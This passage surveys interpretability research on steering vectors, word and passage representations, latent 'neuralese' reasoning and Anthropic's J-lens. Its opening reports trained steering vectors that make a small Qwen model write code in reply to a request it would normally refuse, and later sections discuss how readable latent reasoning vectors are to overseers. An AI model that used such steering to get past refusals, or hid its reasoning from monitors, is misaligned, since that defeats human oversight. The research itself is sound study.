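Jacob G-W found a more extreme case in 2024. He started with a vector that made a small Qwen chat model answer in Python code when added at layer 8. He then trained many new vectors, one after another, to produce the same activations at layer 16 as the first, keeping each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code in response to a request it would normally refuse. Later ones increasingly failed.

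It is unlikely that all of these vectors contain a small amount of one true "code" direction. If vectors are at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosine similarities with any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so with 800 vectors the typical cosine similarity is at most about 0.035. The new vectors had a length of about 20, so each would typically have a component of at most about 0.7 along the shared direction, a tenth of the original vector's length of 7.

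A better explanation is that the later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn inputs at right angles to each other into nearly the same output, and the training searched for such inputs. A reader who repeated the experiment found that the activations at layer 16 were very similar under different code vectors, but not under random ones.

The new vectors did not match the original in every way, and averaging vectors with the same effect sometimes produced a different effect. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them from length 20 to length 7, they stopped working and the model refused as usual. The model also refused when he used the average of the first 20 vectors. That average may have been too short, because the average of 20 vectors at right angles to each other is less than a quarter as long as each of them. When he scaled such averages back up, the model produced code again. Another set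 of vectors made the model pose science problems, but their rescaled average sometimes led it to comply with the harmful request instead.

### One direction for four tasks

Hewitt set out to produce failures of this kind in two experiments published in November 2026. In the first, he trained a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steered the model towards the first task alone, adding α₂v steered it towards the second alone, and so on. One task was to write with negative sentiment, for example when describing a weekly visit to the corner shop. He had used positive sentiment in earlier work, but switched because the model's answers already tended to be positive.

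This contradicts "intensity as scaling", the claim that a longer vector stands for more of the same concept. It is easy to see how a network could behave this way. Let t be the amount of v in the activation, and let r be the function that sets negative numbers to zero, as many neurons do. Then the sum

r(t − 1) − 2r(t − 2) + r(t − 3)

is 1 when t = 2, and 0 when t is at most 1 or at least 3. If later layers write gloomy text when this sum is large, a strength of 2 makes the model gloomy and a strength of 4 does not. A second sum, with each of the three thresholds raised by 2, could switch on a different behaviour at a strength of 4.

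In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered for their own task, but whose sum steered for an unrelated third task. This contradicts "composition as addition". Again, three neurons are enough to show how it could happen. Suppose they receive the first two numbers of the activation, x and y, which start at zero:

| Vector added | Task A: r(x − y) | Task B: r(y − x) | Task C: r(x + y − 1) |
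|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ = (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two neurons cancel when both vectors are present, while the third activates only when both are. Testing v₁ and v₂ separately would therefore not reveal task C.

Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent with a "KL-regularised likelihood" objective. An objective of this type has the general form

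log P(desired response | prompt, steering) − β × KL

where KL measures how far the steered model's predictions have moved from those of the original model. The first term rewards the desired behaviour. The second discourages changes that the behaviour doesn't require, and β sets the balance between them.

Both experiments show that vectors with strange behavior exist. Hewitt used gradient descent to look for them, and a vector with thousands of numbers gives that search a lot of freedom. We therefore can't infer from the results how often ordinary steering vectors change their meaning when scaled or added. Some combinations work as intended. Beaglehole and colleagues combined dishonesty with Shakespearean English, and Kocielnik and colleagues could usually move a model's choices and its self-description together by adding two vectors. But Hewitt also cites two studies, by van der Weij and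 colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026), that found it hard to steer reliably for several concepts at once, although both offer techniques that help.

### Whether trained vectors are natural

One objection to Hewitt is that his vectors are artificial. Gradient descent may have found inputs that the model would never produce by itself, and the model's response to them would then be weak evidence of how it represents concepts. A difference in means at least comes from activations on real text.

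Hewitt anticipates this reply and rejects it. He sees no reason to call a difference in means or a direction from a sparse autoencoder more natural than a trained vector. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is odd too, and it need not resemble any single activation. He also cites work in which trained vectors steer better and damage the text's quality less. He thinks anyone who believes the distinction matters should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition rules out his examples, and he considers it quite possible that such a definition exists.

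The point about performance depends on how researchers train the vectors. On AxBench, supervised steering vectors came last, well behind the difference in means, but Hewitt relies on work that used other training objectives. Steering well is also weak evidence that a vector is natural. Jacob G-W's code vectors steered well too, and it is hard to believe that the model uses hundreds of separate directions to decide whether to write code.

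Asking whether the steered activation could have occurred on ordinary text doesn't help much either. Steering with a difference in means can also fail this test. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a blog post about Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, describes the criticism that adding a vector can change an activation's length so much that the result falls outside the model's usual range. It is also unclear what to compare, since the vector might be normal in size and direction but appear in a context where the model would never produce it.

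A more promising definition would be based on how the model uses the direction when nobody is steering. A researcher could measure how far ordinary activations extend along v, and whether they ever reach the four lengths that Hewitt used. The researcher could then remove the component along v and see whether the model got worse at the corresponding tasks. A direction that matters only after someone adds it would fail this test. The "loop direction" in the small Qwen model passed a similar one, because removing what the model itself added along it reduced the looping.

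Another possible criterion is whether vectors preserve the relations between concepts. Abootorabi and colleagues found that vectors computed from differences in activations partly reproduced the circle of human values, while optimised vectors did not. This is some evidence that the extraction method affects what a vector means, as well as how well it performs. Hewitt sees some merit in Africa's (2026) argument that differences in means are natural in a certain sense, but doubts that steering with them is a natural intervention. A difference in means might still change its effect at some untested strength, so even a vector that meets these criteria has to be tested at the strengths people intend to use.

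### All features or only some

Hewitt credits Smith (2024) with distinguishing two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form holds that models represent all features linearly, and the weak form holds that they represent at least some features linearly. A single nonlinear feature would refute the strong form. Hewitt accepts that his experiments do not refute the weak form, since other directions may be linear even if the ones he tested are not.

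He objects to relying on linearity in practice. If a direction behaves linearly in some contexts, the hypothesis is an interesting approximation. That isn't enough for a safety monitor or a steering system, which has to work in contexts nobody has examined. He therefore recommends that researchers expect a model to respond to any intervention in a complicated way, and focus on testing what the intervention does.

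Csordás and colleagues (2024) had already found a nonlinear representation in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. They trained the networks to repeat sequences, and the networks learned an "onion-like" code, in which the size of a component, and not only its direction, indicates an item's position. This is a clear exception to the strong form, but those networks are quite unlike today's language models, so Hewitt wanted an example from ordinary models and common steering tasks.

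Days of the week and months of the year provide an example from language models themselves. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that models arrange them in rings. A ring makes sense for concepts that repeat, because it puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line would put them at opposite ends. In an idealised ring, the seven days are about 51 degrees apart, and day number k, starting with Monday as 0, has the position

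(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Monday is then at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The difference between them, (−0.38, 0.78), moves Monday one day forwards when added to it. Adding the same vector to Thursday, which is at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22). This point is outside the ring and 18 degrees back from Thursday, towards Wednesday. Moving every day forwards by one day requires rotating the activation by 51 degrees, which adding a fixed vector cannot do.

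A ring is a mild exception, however, because a researcher can still identify the day with dot products. The activation for Thursday has a larger dot product with Thursday's position than with any other day's. Hewitt describes such features as cyclic concepts with cyclic representations that can still be read out linearly. They also fit Anthropic's version of the hypothesis, which allows a concept to occupy several dimensions, but they count against the narrower idea that every concept has one direction and gets stronger further along it.

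Some researchers have begun to steer along curves instead of straight lines. The blog post *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reproduces work by Sarfati and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, on the curved surfaces that represent a model's beliefs. Its author expects methods that follow these surfaces to steer better. In the ring of days, such a method would keep the activation on the circle as it moved from Thursday to Friday. It would also have to account for where on the circle the activation started, which a fixed steering vector does not.

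## How words, passages and reasoning steps are packed into single vectors

Researchers usually build a steering vector to represent one concept, but the activations a model computes often have to combine several things, such as the pieces of a word or the numbers in a calculation. The simplest case is a word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens.

### Words built from meaningless pieces

Llama-2-7b receives the word "northeastern" as the four tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. It receives "Hawaii" as two tokens and "hawaii" as four. Models usually process such words correctly, so at some point they presumably compute a vector for the whole word.

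Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked for signs of this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes on the activation at one token to predict that token, the next one, or one of the three before it. In the first few layers, the probes could identify "Star" from the activation at "Wars". Their accuracy then fell sharply, both for the earlier tokens and for "Wars" itself. The last tokens of ordinary words showed the same drop, while at other tokens accuracy declined more gradually. The loss of information about earlier tokens might seem surprising, because previous work had found that models gather information about a name at its last token.

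They call this effect token erasure and think it happens because the model replaces the pieces with a vector for the whole word or name. The probes can't confirm that the information is gone, since a linear probe may miss information that is still there in another form.

To find more words of this kind, they turned the effect into a score. For a probe that reads position t, let

δ(t, i) = (probability of the correct token at layer 1) − (probability at layer 9)

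where i is 0 if the probe must name the current token, −1 for the previous one and −2 for the one before that. A sequence of n tokens then has the erasure score

ψ = [δ(last, 0) + drops for earlier tokens inside the sequence − drops for tokens outside it] / (1 + 2n)

Suppose "Calgary" is split into the tokens "Cal", "g" and "ary", and that at "ary" the probability drops by 0.8 for each of the three tokens, with no drops anywhere else. The full word scores (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8)/7 ≈ 0.34. The fragment "g" + "ary" scores (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8)/5 = 0.16, because the model also erased "Cal", which is outside the fragment. The subtraction therefore helps identify where a word begins.

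Feucht and colleagues scored every sequence in a document, kept the highest-scoring one, then the highest-scoring one that didn't overlap with it, and so on. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they collected about 1,800 sequences that appeared more than once for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9% were words or names, such as "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota". The rest included fragments like "enn State". For Llama-3-8b, the list had about 900 entries, and at most 5% were words or names. That model's vocabulary has four times as many tokens, so more words are single tokens, and its list contained more phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income".

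The method also found few of the multi-token words in the articles, less than 2% even for Llama-2-7b. It is hard to say how many of the strange entries in its list are mistakes, because nobody knows exactly which units a model uses. A model might well treat "by per capita income" as one unit, for example, because the phrase is common in Wikipedia articles about American towns.

### The inner lexicon

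A more direct test is to take the activation from a word's last token and see whether the model can use it as a word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, gave Llama-2-7b the prompt "Repeat this word twice" and inserted such an activation in place of the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the tokens of the original word in up to 64% of cases. This is good evidence that one vector can identify a whole word, especially since the model never received these vectors as inputs in training. For 22.6% of the words, though, no layer's activation worked.

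Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether activations distinguish real words from nonsense. They shuffled the tokens of 10,000 real words to make nonwords with plausible beginnings and endings. A classifier that compared each activation with its four nearest neighbours told the two groups apart with 89% accuracy at the last token, but only 61% at the token before it. The model therefore seems to respond to complete words, not just to tokens that often occur together.

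They describe the result as an "inner lexicon" that is larger than the tokenizer's list, and they think MLPs supply its entries. In one test, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and found the MLP outputs at "ing" that pointed towards the whole word. Removing these outputs, which came from about 5% of the layers, reduced the share of words they could recover from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. The model's answers also depended on these outputs. When they split country names in the same way, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. This fell to 41% when they removed the outputs for the country's name, and to 74% when they removed random ones.

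The fused vectors can also serve as new tokens. Kaplan and colleagues converted them into new rows for the embedding and unembedding matrices, then briefly trained only those rows. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model correctly predicted the new tokens 40.2% of the time, compared with 11.7% when the new rows started from an average of the pieces' embeddings. So the fused vector for a word contains something that the average does not.

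Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how a model combines the pieces of a word. They split words that Llama-2-7b normally receives whole and compared the activations of the whole and split versions near the end of the model. The cosine similarity was 0.91 between "po" + "or" and "poor", but only 0.48 between "err" + "or" and "error". The position of the split also matters. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology", but after "advance" + "d" it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

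"Po" + "or" and "err" + "or" end in the same token, so the difference between them has to come from the first token, through attention. For thousands of such pairs, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of the model's second attention layer from the successful word into the failed one, which moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word. For pairs with the same first token, such as the successful "fo" + "lder" and the failed "fo" + "od", copying the attention output moved the result by only 1%, but copying the MLP's output in the same layer moved it by 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the first token, and the MLP combines it with the last one. They found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, spread over one to ten layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that parts of this process can be seen in a model's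 weights without running it on any text.

It is less clear whether the MLP looks up a stored word or computes it from the pieces. Busigin and Pinter reject the look-up account because the result improved smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output up from zero to normal strength. This seems a weak argument, because halving a looked-up vector would also weaken its effect. A better test would change the MLP's input gradually and check whether its output jumped from one word to another. The disagreement may also be smaller than it sounds, since Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors contributing to each word.

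Busigin and Pinter could also predict failures early. By the third layer, a difference in means between successful and failed splits separated the two with an AUROC of 0.94, or 0.97 for words in real sentences. But their method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it can't cover "northeastern", which the tokenizer always splits.

### How much text fits into one vector

If one vector can hold a word, it might also hold a passage. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, begin with an upper limit. If a vector has d numbers of b bits each, and the model has V different tokens, the vector can specify at most

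L = d × b / log₂ V

tokens. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters uses vectors of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 32,768 bits. Picking one token out of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the vector has room for about 1,931 tokens, or several pages of text.

To see how much a model could recover in practice, they trained a separate vector for each text. They placed the vector in front of the text and adjusted it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the model predicted the text's tokens. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens, given the vector and the correct preceding tokens.

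| Model | Longest text from books (tokens) | Longest sequence of random words (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

A vector can hold more text from books than random words because the model can already predict part of a book, so the vector only has to supply the rest. Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit depends on a text's total cross-entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is for the model without the vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, one vector could remove about 2,100 bits of uncertainty from book text and about 2,300 from random words. The model could not exactly reproduce texts with more uncertainty than that. Fan fiction published after the models' release gave nearly the same results as the books, so the models were not simply reproducing memorized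 training text.

These figures are less than a tenth of the 32,768 bits in the calculation. How much text fits in a vector depends on the model as well as the vector's size. A single vector held only 128 tokens for Pythia-2.8B, a quarter as many as for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

Gradient descent found each of these vectors in a separate search, and the experiment is not evidence that models produce similar ones in normal use. It therefore doesn't show that ordinary activations contain hidden pages of text. The vectors are also more like compressed files than words, because the only known way to find out which passage one holds is to have the model generate it.

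### Storing features and reading them out

Most interpretability methods look for something simpler than a whole passage, namely a few features added together. With superposition, a vector can store more features than it has numbers. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many more, and they separate two claims that people often treat as one. "Linear representation" is the familiar idea that an activation h is a sum of feature vectors a₁ to aₘ, one for each of m possible features, multiplied by their amounts z₁ to zₘ. "Linear accessibility" means that a dot product can recover each amount, so that for every feature there is a probe vector b with

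bᵢ · h ≈ zᵢ

The first claim does not guarantee the second. Suppose that at most k of the m features are present at once. If a researcher may use any decoding method, classical results show that the number of dimensions needed grows like

k log(m/k)

If every feature must be readable with a dot product, Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor, and that no scheme can do with fewer than about

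(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

The k² comes from interference. When a probe measures one feature, each of the others adds a small error equal to its amount times the overlap bᵢ · aⱼ. These errors can all have the same sign, so to keep their total below some tolerance ε, each overlap must be smaller than about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. To make that smaller than ε/k, d must be larger than k²/ε². The factor log m is needed because, among many features, a few pairs will overlap more than usual. A nonlinear method can avoid much of this problem by searching for the sparsest combination of features that adds up to the activation.

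The table shows how the three formulas grow for a million possible features, using natural logarithms and leaving out constants. The numbers are useful for comparing rows, but they do not give the size a real model would need.

| Features present (k) | Storage, any decoding | Linear readout, lower bound | Linear readout, enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 190 | 345 |
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
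| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |

If twice as many features are present at once, storing them takes roughly twice as many dimensions, while four times as many are enough to read them linearly. The total number of possible features matters much less, because both amounts grow only logarithmically with it. A vector can therefore hold a huge vocabulary of linearly readable features as long as only a few appear in each text.

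Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and an activation function to the probe doesn't help much. A single neuron in the next layer works this way, so it has nearly the same limit as a linear probe. Several layers together might recover more.

Their framework also shows why the best vector for detecting a feature may be a poor choice for steering. Suppose "cat" has the feature vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6). These vectors overlap a lot, but the probes (1, −1.33) for "cat" and (0, 1.67) for "happy" still separate the features perfectly, because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's vector. Adding the "happy" feature vector to an activation raises the "happy" probe's reading by 1 and leaves the "cat" probe's reading unchanged. Adding the "happy" probe instead raises the "happy" reading by about 2.8 and lowers the "cat" reading by about 2.2, so steering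 with it would also push the model away from cats. This may partly explain why linear probes steered so badly on AxBench even though they detected concepts so well.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. But each written token conveys little information. By Kuratov and colleagues' calculation, choosing a token takes at most 17 bits, while the activation it came from has room for tens of thousands. In latent reasoning, the model skips the writing and feeds its last activation straight back in as the next input:

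next input = final-layer activation at the current position

Some people call the resulting vectors "neuralese". Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) describes a study by the start-up Emergence in which AI agents invented shorthand and gave words new meanings. This slang is not neuralese, because the agents sent it to each other as written text rather than as internal vectors.

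*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a latent reasoning model called Coconut. It starts as a model that writes out its reasoning steps. Each stage of training replaces another written step with a vector, until no written steps remain. The training objective scores only the remaining text, so nothing directly specifies what the vectors should contain.

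CODI, a later method, trains one model in two modes at once. As a "teacher", the model writes out the steps and the answer. As a "student", it produces a fixed number of vectors, often six, and then the answer. Training minimises the sum of

- the error in the teacher's written steps and answer
- the error in the student's answer
- the difference between the teacher's and the student's activations just before the answer

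The last term pushes the student toward the internal state it would have reached by writing the steps out. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), this makes the student's vectors more likely to follow a similar series of steps.

### Intermediate results in the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B and applied the logit lens to their reasoning vectors. In one test problem, Carmen does 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to find her total time. The steps are 3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In a Coconut model, 30, 40 and 70 were the top tokens at three of the vectors, in that order. The top tokens at the other vectors were mostly formatting marks.

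To check this on many arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote an algorithm that looks for the steps of a correct solution among the top ten tokens at each vector. Depending on the model, it found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly and for 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. It found solutions to other problems at most 8% of the time, so the top-ten lists did not match just any solution. The algorithm could also take numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because their vectors usually contained the results of the steps but not the numbers that went into them.

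Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tested whether the vectors respond to changes in the question. If the vector showing 30 holds 10 × 3, changing the 3 to a 4 should make it show 40. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, 93% of correct answers had a full chain of steps that each passed at least one of three such checks, and 67% had a chain that passed all three. This is better evidence than the logit lens alone, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model uses the vectors to reach its answer.

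In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested this directly with a tiny CODI model. The model had to start with one number and repeatedly multiply by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 3, 10 and 7, the first step gives 3 × 10 + 1 = 31, and the second gives 31 × 7 + 1 = 218, which leaves 18.

With two steps, the logit lens showed the intermediate result at all six vectors. Liang and Pan then changed the second input so that the model answered incorrectly, and restored activations from the original run at one position at a time. Restoring them at the marker that opens the latent reasoning could bring accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first vector brought it to about 80% and the second to about 70%, but restoring a later vector made no difference. In another test, they let the answer position read from only one vector.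 Any one of the first four was enough for most of the accuracy, but neither of the last two was. So the intermediate result helped produce the answer, but it was also visible in vectors that contributed little. The last input reached the answer position by a separate, direct route.

When the task had three steps, both intermediate results appeared in the vectors, but with four or more steps, only the last one or two did, and giving the model up to 20 vectors did not reliably help.

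The choice of 50 also mattered. When Liang and Pan replaced it with a prime such as 41, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results disappeared from the vectors. They attribute this to how much information the model has to store. With 50, different histories often lead to the same value. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31, so the model doesn't have to store which one it started from. With 41 this never happens, because multiplying by any nonzero number keeps different values distinct. The model therefore has to track the whole history, which it apparently fails to do. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a second task without modular arithmetic, where they could directly control how often different states merged.

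### When the vectors make no difference

Hao and colleagues thought a single vector could represent several possible next steps at once, so that Coconut could explore many paths in parallel. Their evidence came largely from logic puzzles, in which the model must work out whether something belongs to a category by following a chain of "is a" statements. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the models almost always gave the same answer with or without the latent reasoning on two standard sets of such puzzles.

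To see where the advantage over ordinary models came from, they trained models that could answer directly, after written steps, or after latent reasoning. On the logic puzzles, these models were as accurate answering directly as using the vectors, to within half a percentage point, so the advantage had come from training on worked solutions. Coconut may still search in parallel while it reads the question, but it doesn't need the vectors to do so on these puzzles. The vectors did help on the arithmetic problems, although written reasoning was still more accurate.

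This helps to explain a more pessimistic result from *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, in which Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models answering one question the reasoning from another. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 62.8% to 43.4% when the swapped reasoning was written out, but stayed at 61% when it was in Coconut's vectors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders. That seems right for these models, but the researchers had trained them on one of the logic puzzle sets where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the vectors weren't needed. Training on problems that a model can solve without the vectors does little to teach it to put useful information in them.

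Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, take a more favourable view. They found that a linear map could turn latent vectors into good approximations of the activations from written steps. When they applied the unembedding to the vectors, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time. They call the vectors "faithful" encodings of the reasoning, but their own interventions suggest that the vectors play a limited role. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Inserting vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, while doing the same with written reasoning changed 95%. Nudging an early vector in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed up to 24.1% of answers. This shows that the model responds to the vector, but it is weaker evidence of what the vector meant before the nudge, just as successful steering is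 weak evidence of a direction's normal use.

The two training methods also produce different kinds of vectors. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) found that, from step to step, CODI's vectors settle towards a stable pattern, while Coconut's spread apart. A dictionary of neuralese for one model may therefore be of little use for the other.

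Even the readable vectors may be readable because of the written solutions used in training. Liang and Pan found that intermediate results were still visible when they removed only the term that matches the student's activations to the teacher's, but not when they also removed the teacher's written steps. A model that learned latent reasoning without written solutions, for instance during its initial training, might use intermediate vectors that the logit lens cannot turn into numbers or words.

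## The J-lens and the vocabulary of unspoken words

The logit lens finds a word in an activation only if the activation already points in the direction the last layer uses for that word. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, avoids this requirement by measuring how a middle layer affects what the model may write later. This gives every token its own direction at every layer. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that these directions serve as a vocabulary of words that the model reasons with, a few at a time, without writing them.

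### From a nudge to a word

The method starts with a text and an activation h in some middle layer. If we nudge one number in h, the model's final activations change slightly, both at the same position and at later ones. Recording these changes for every number in h gives a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues computed it across 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and took the average:

J = average of ∂(final activation at position t′) / ∂(activation h at position t), for all t′ ≥ t

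To read an activation, they multiply it by J, rescale the result as the model normally would, and apply the unembedding matrix U:

token probabilities = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Each row of UJ is the direction for one token, called its J-lens vector. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with h.

The averaging separates a word's general role from its role in a particular text. Suppose activations have two numbers. In one text, raising the first number by 1 raises the score of "spider" by 2, and raising the second by 1 raises the score by 3. In another text, the effects are 2 and −3. The average is (2, 0), so the second number, whose effect depends on the context, drops out of the "spider" vector. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that, in open models, J-lens directions had more consistent effects across contexts, and across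 distances in the text, than random directions did.

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J is the identity matrix, so h goes straight to the unembedding. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top token from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. Readers can try a similar question on a Qwen model in Neuronpedia's online demonstration, *jacobian lens*.

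The tuned lens also corrects for changes between layers, using a linear map with an offset trained to match the model's final prediction. It therefore predicts well but shows intermediate steps poorly. On a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out Mars and then its colour, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards (numbering the last layer 100). The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but the best at recovering known intermediate concepts on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues tried, though its margin over the logit lens was modest on two of them.

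Much of that margin seems to come from counting effects on later tokens. In Anthropic's comparisons, a J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the Jacobian is largest for positions close together and for a few positions with strong links to many others. Keeping only the strongest pairs of positions improved the lens, so a plain average over all later positions probably includes a lot of noise.

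### The J-space

As with SAE features, there are more J-lens vectors than numbers in an activation, so many different sums can rebuild the same one. To get a more informative description, Gurnee and colleagues allow only short sums with no negative amounts:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with every c ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

The J-space is the set of all such sums. An activation's J-space part is the sum closest to it, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space. Each activation can use a different 25 vectors, so the J-space is not a separate region of the model or a fixed group of dimensions.

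The figure of 25 comes from adding J-lens vectors to the sum until the next one improved it less than a random direction would. The median number of vectors was about 25 in the middle layers and close to zero in the first third of the model, where readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether this is because early layers contain no words ready for use or because the average Jacobian describes those layers badly.

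The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions explain, so a J-lens readout leaves most of the activation undescribed. *J-Space* points out that this figure doesn't measure the share of dimensions the J-space part uses or the share of information it holds.

A readout with 25 active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate concepts. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", the readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read a list of 80 related words, nearly the whole list appeared in the readout after the first few words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had already read appeared at a time. A cluster of animal words therefore probably represents the category "animals" rather than a separate thought for each word.

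### Swapping one word for another

A readout may list words that play no part in the computation. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swap the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation and let the model continue. Suppose the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (3, 0.5, 2), which contains 3 units of soccer and 0.5 of rugby. The final 2 represents everything else. The swap changes the activation to (0.5, 3, 2).

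Real J-lens vectors are rarely at right angles, so dot products alone would count their overlap twice. If "rugby" were (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (3, 0, 0) would have a dot product of 1.8 with it, although 3 units of soccer account for the activation completely. The general formula avoids this:

c = V⁺h, then h′ = h + V(c swapped − c)

V has the two vectors as its columns, and multiplying h by the pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amounts of each vector that together best match h, here 3 and 0. Unlike ordinary steering, the swap removes one concept while adding the other, and the activation determines the amount.

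When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped it with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they added the vector for "lightning" while the model read a question about whether somebody had planted a thought in its activations. The model named lightning as the thought but did not write the word earlier in its answer, so the vector made the word available without forcing the model to write it immediately.

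### Splitting a concept vector in two

These results are less surprising than they look, because a J-lens vector is constructed to make a particular word more likely when it is added. A better test starts with a vector obtained without the J-lens.

Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to "tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and the rest. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector. They scaled every change to the same size and repeated the naming test with 14 categories, such as sports and countries.

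Swapping with pure J-lens vectors put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Swapping with only the J-space parts of the concept vectors did so in 59%, and swapping with the remaining parts did so in only 5%. That 5% disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values throughout the later layers, so the remaining parts seem to have worked by putting the concept back into the J-space.

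This is stronger evidence than the readout because the larger part of each vector also differed between soccer and rugby. If any representation of the concept could determine the answer, that part should have done so too. But the model has to say a word in this test, and the J-space part is made up of directions chosen for their effect on words. Questions in which the swapped word is not the answer avoid this problem.

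### Unspoken steps in reasoning

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to work out "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Sonnet 4.5, its answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

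They repeated the split on 90 questions. This time, they computed the independent vector by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept in different ways, then subtracting the average for all the intermediate concepts. Its J-space part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

| Vectors exchanged | Naming: new item among the top five answers | Two-step questions: matching new answer comes first |
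|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of an independent vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The second column of results is the best evidence that J-lens vectors represent concepts the model computes with. But it is less clear-cut than the first column, because the rest of the vector changed more than a quarter of the answers before the J-space was held fixed.

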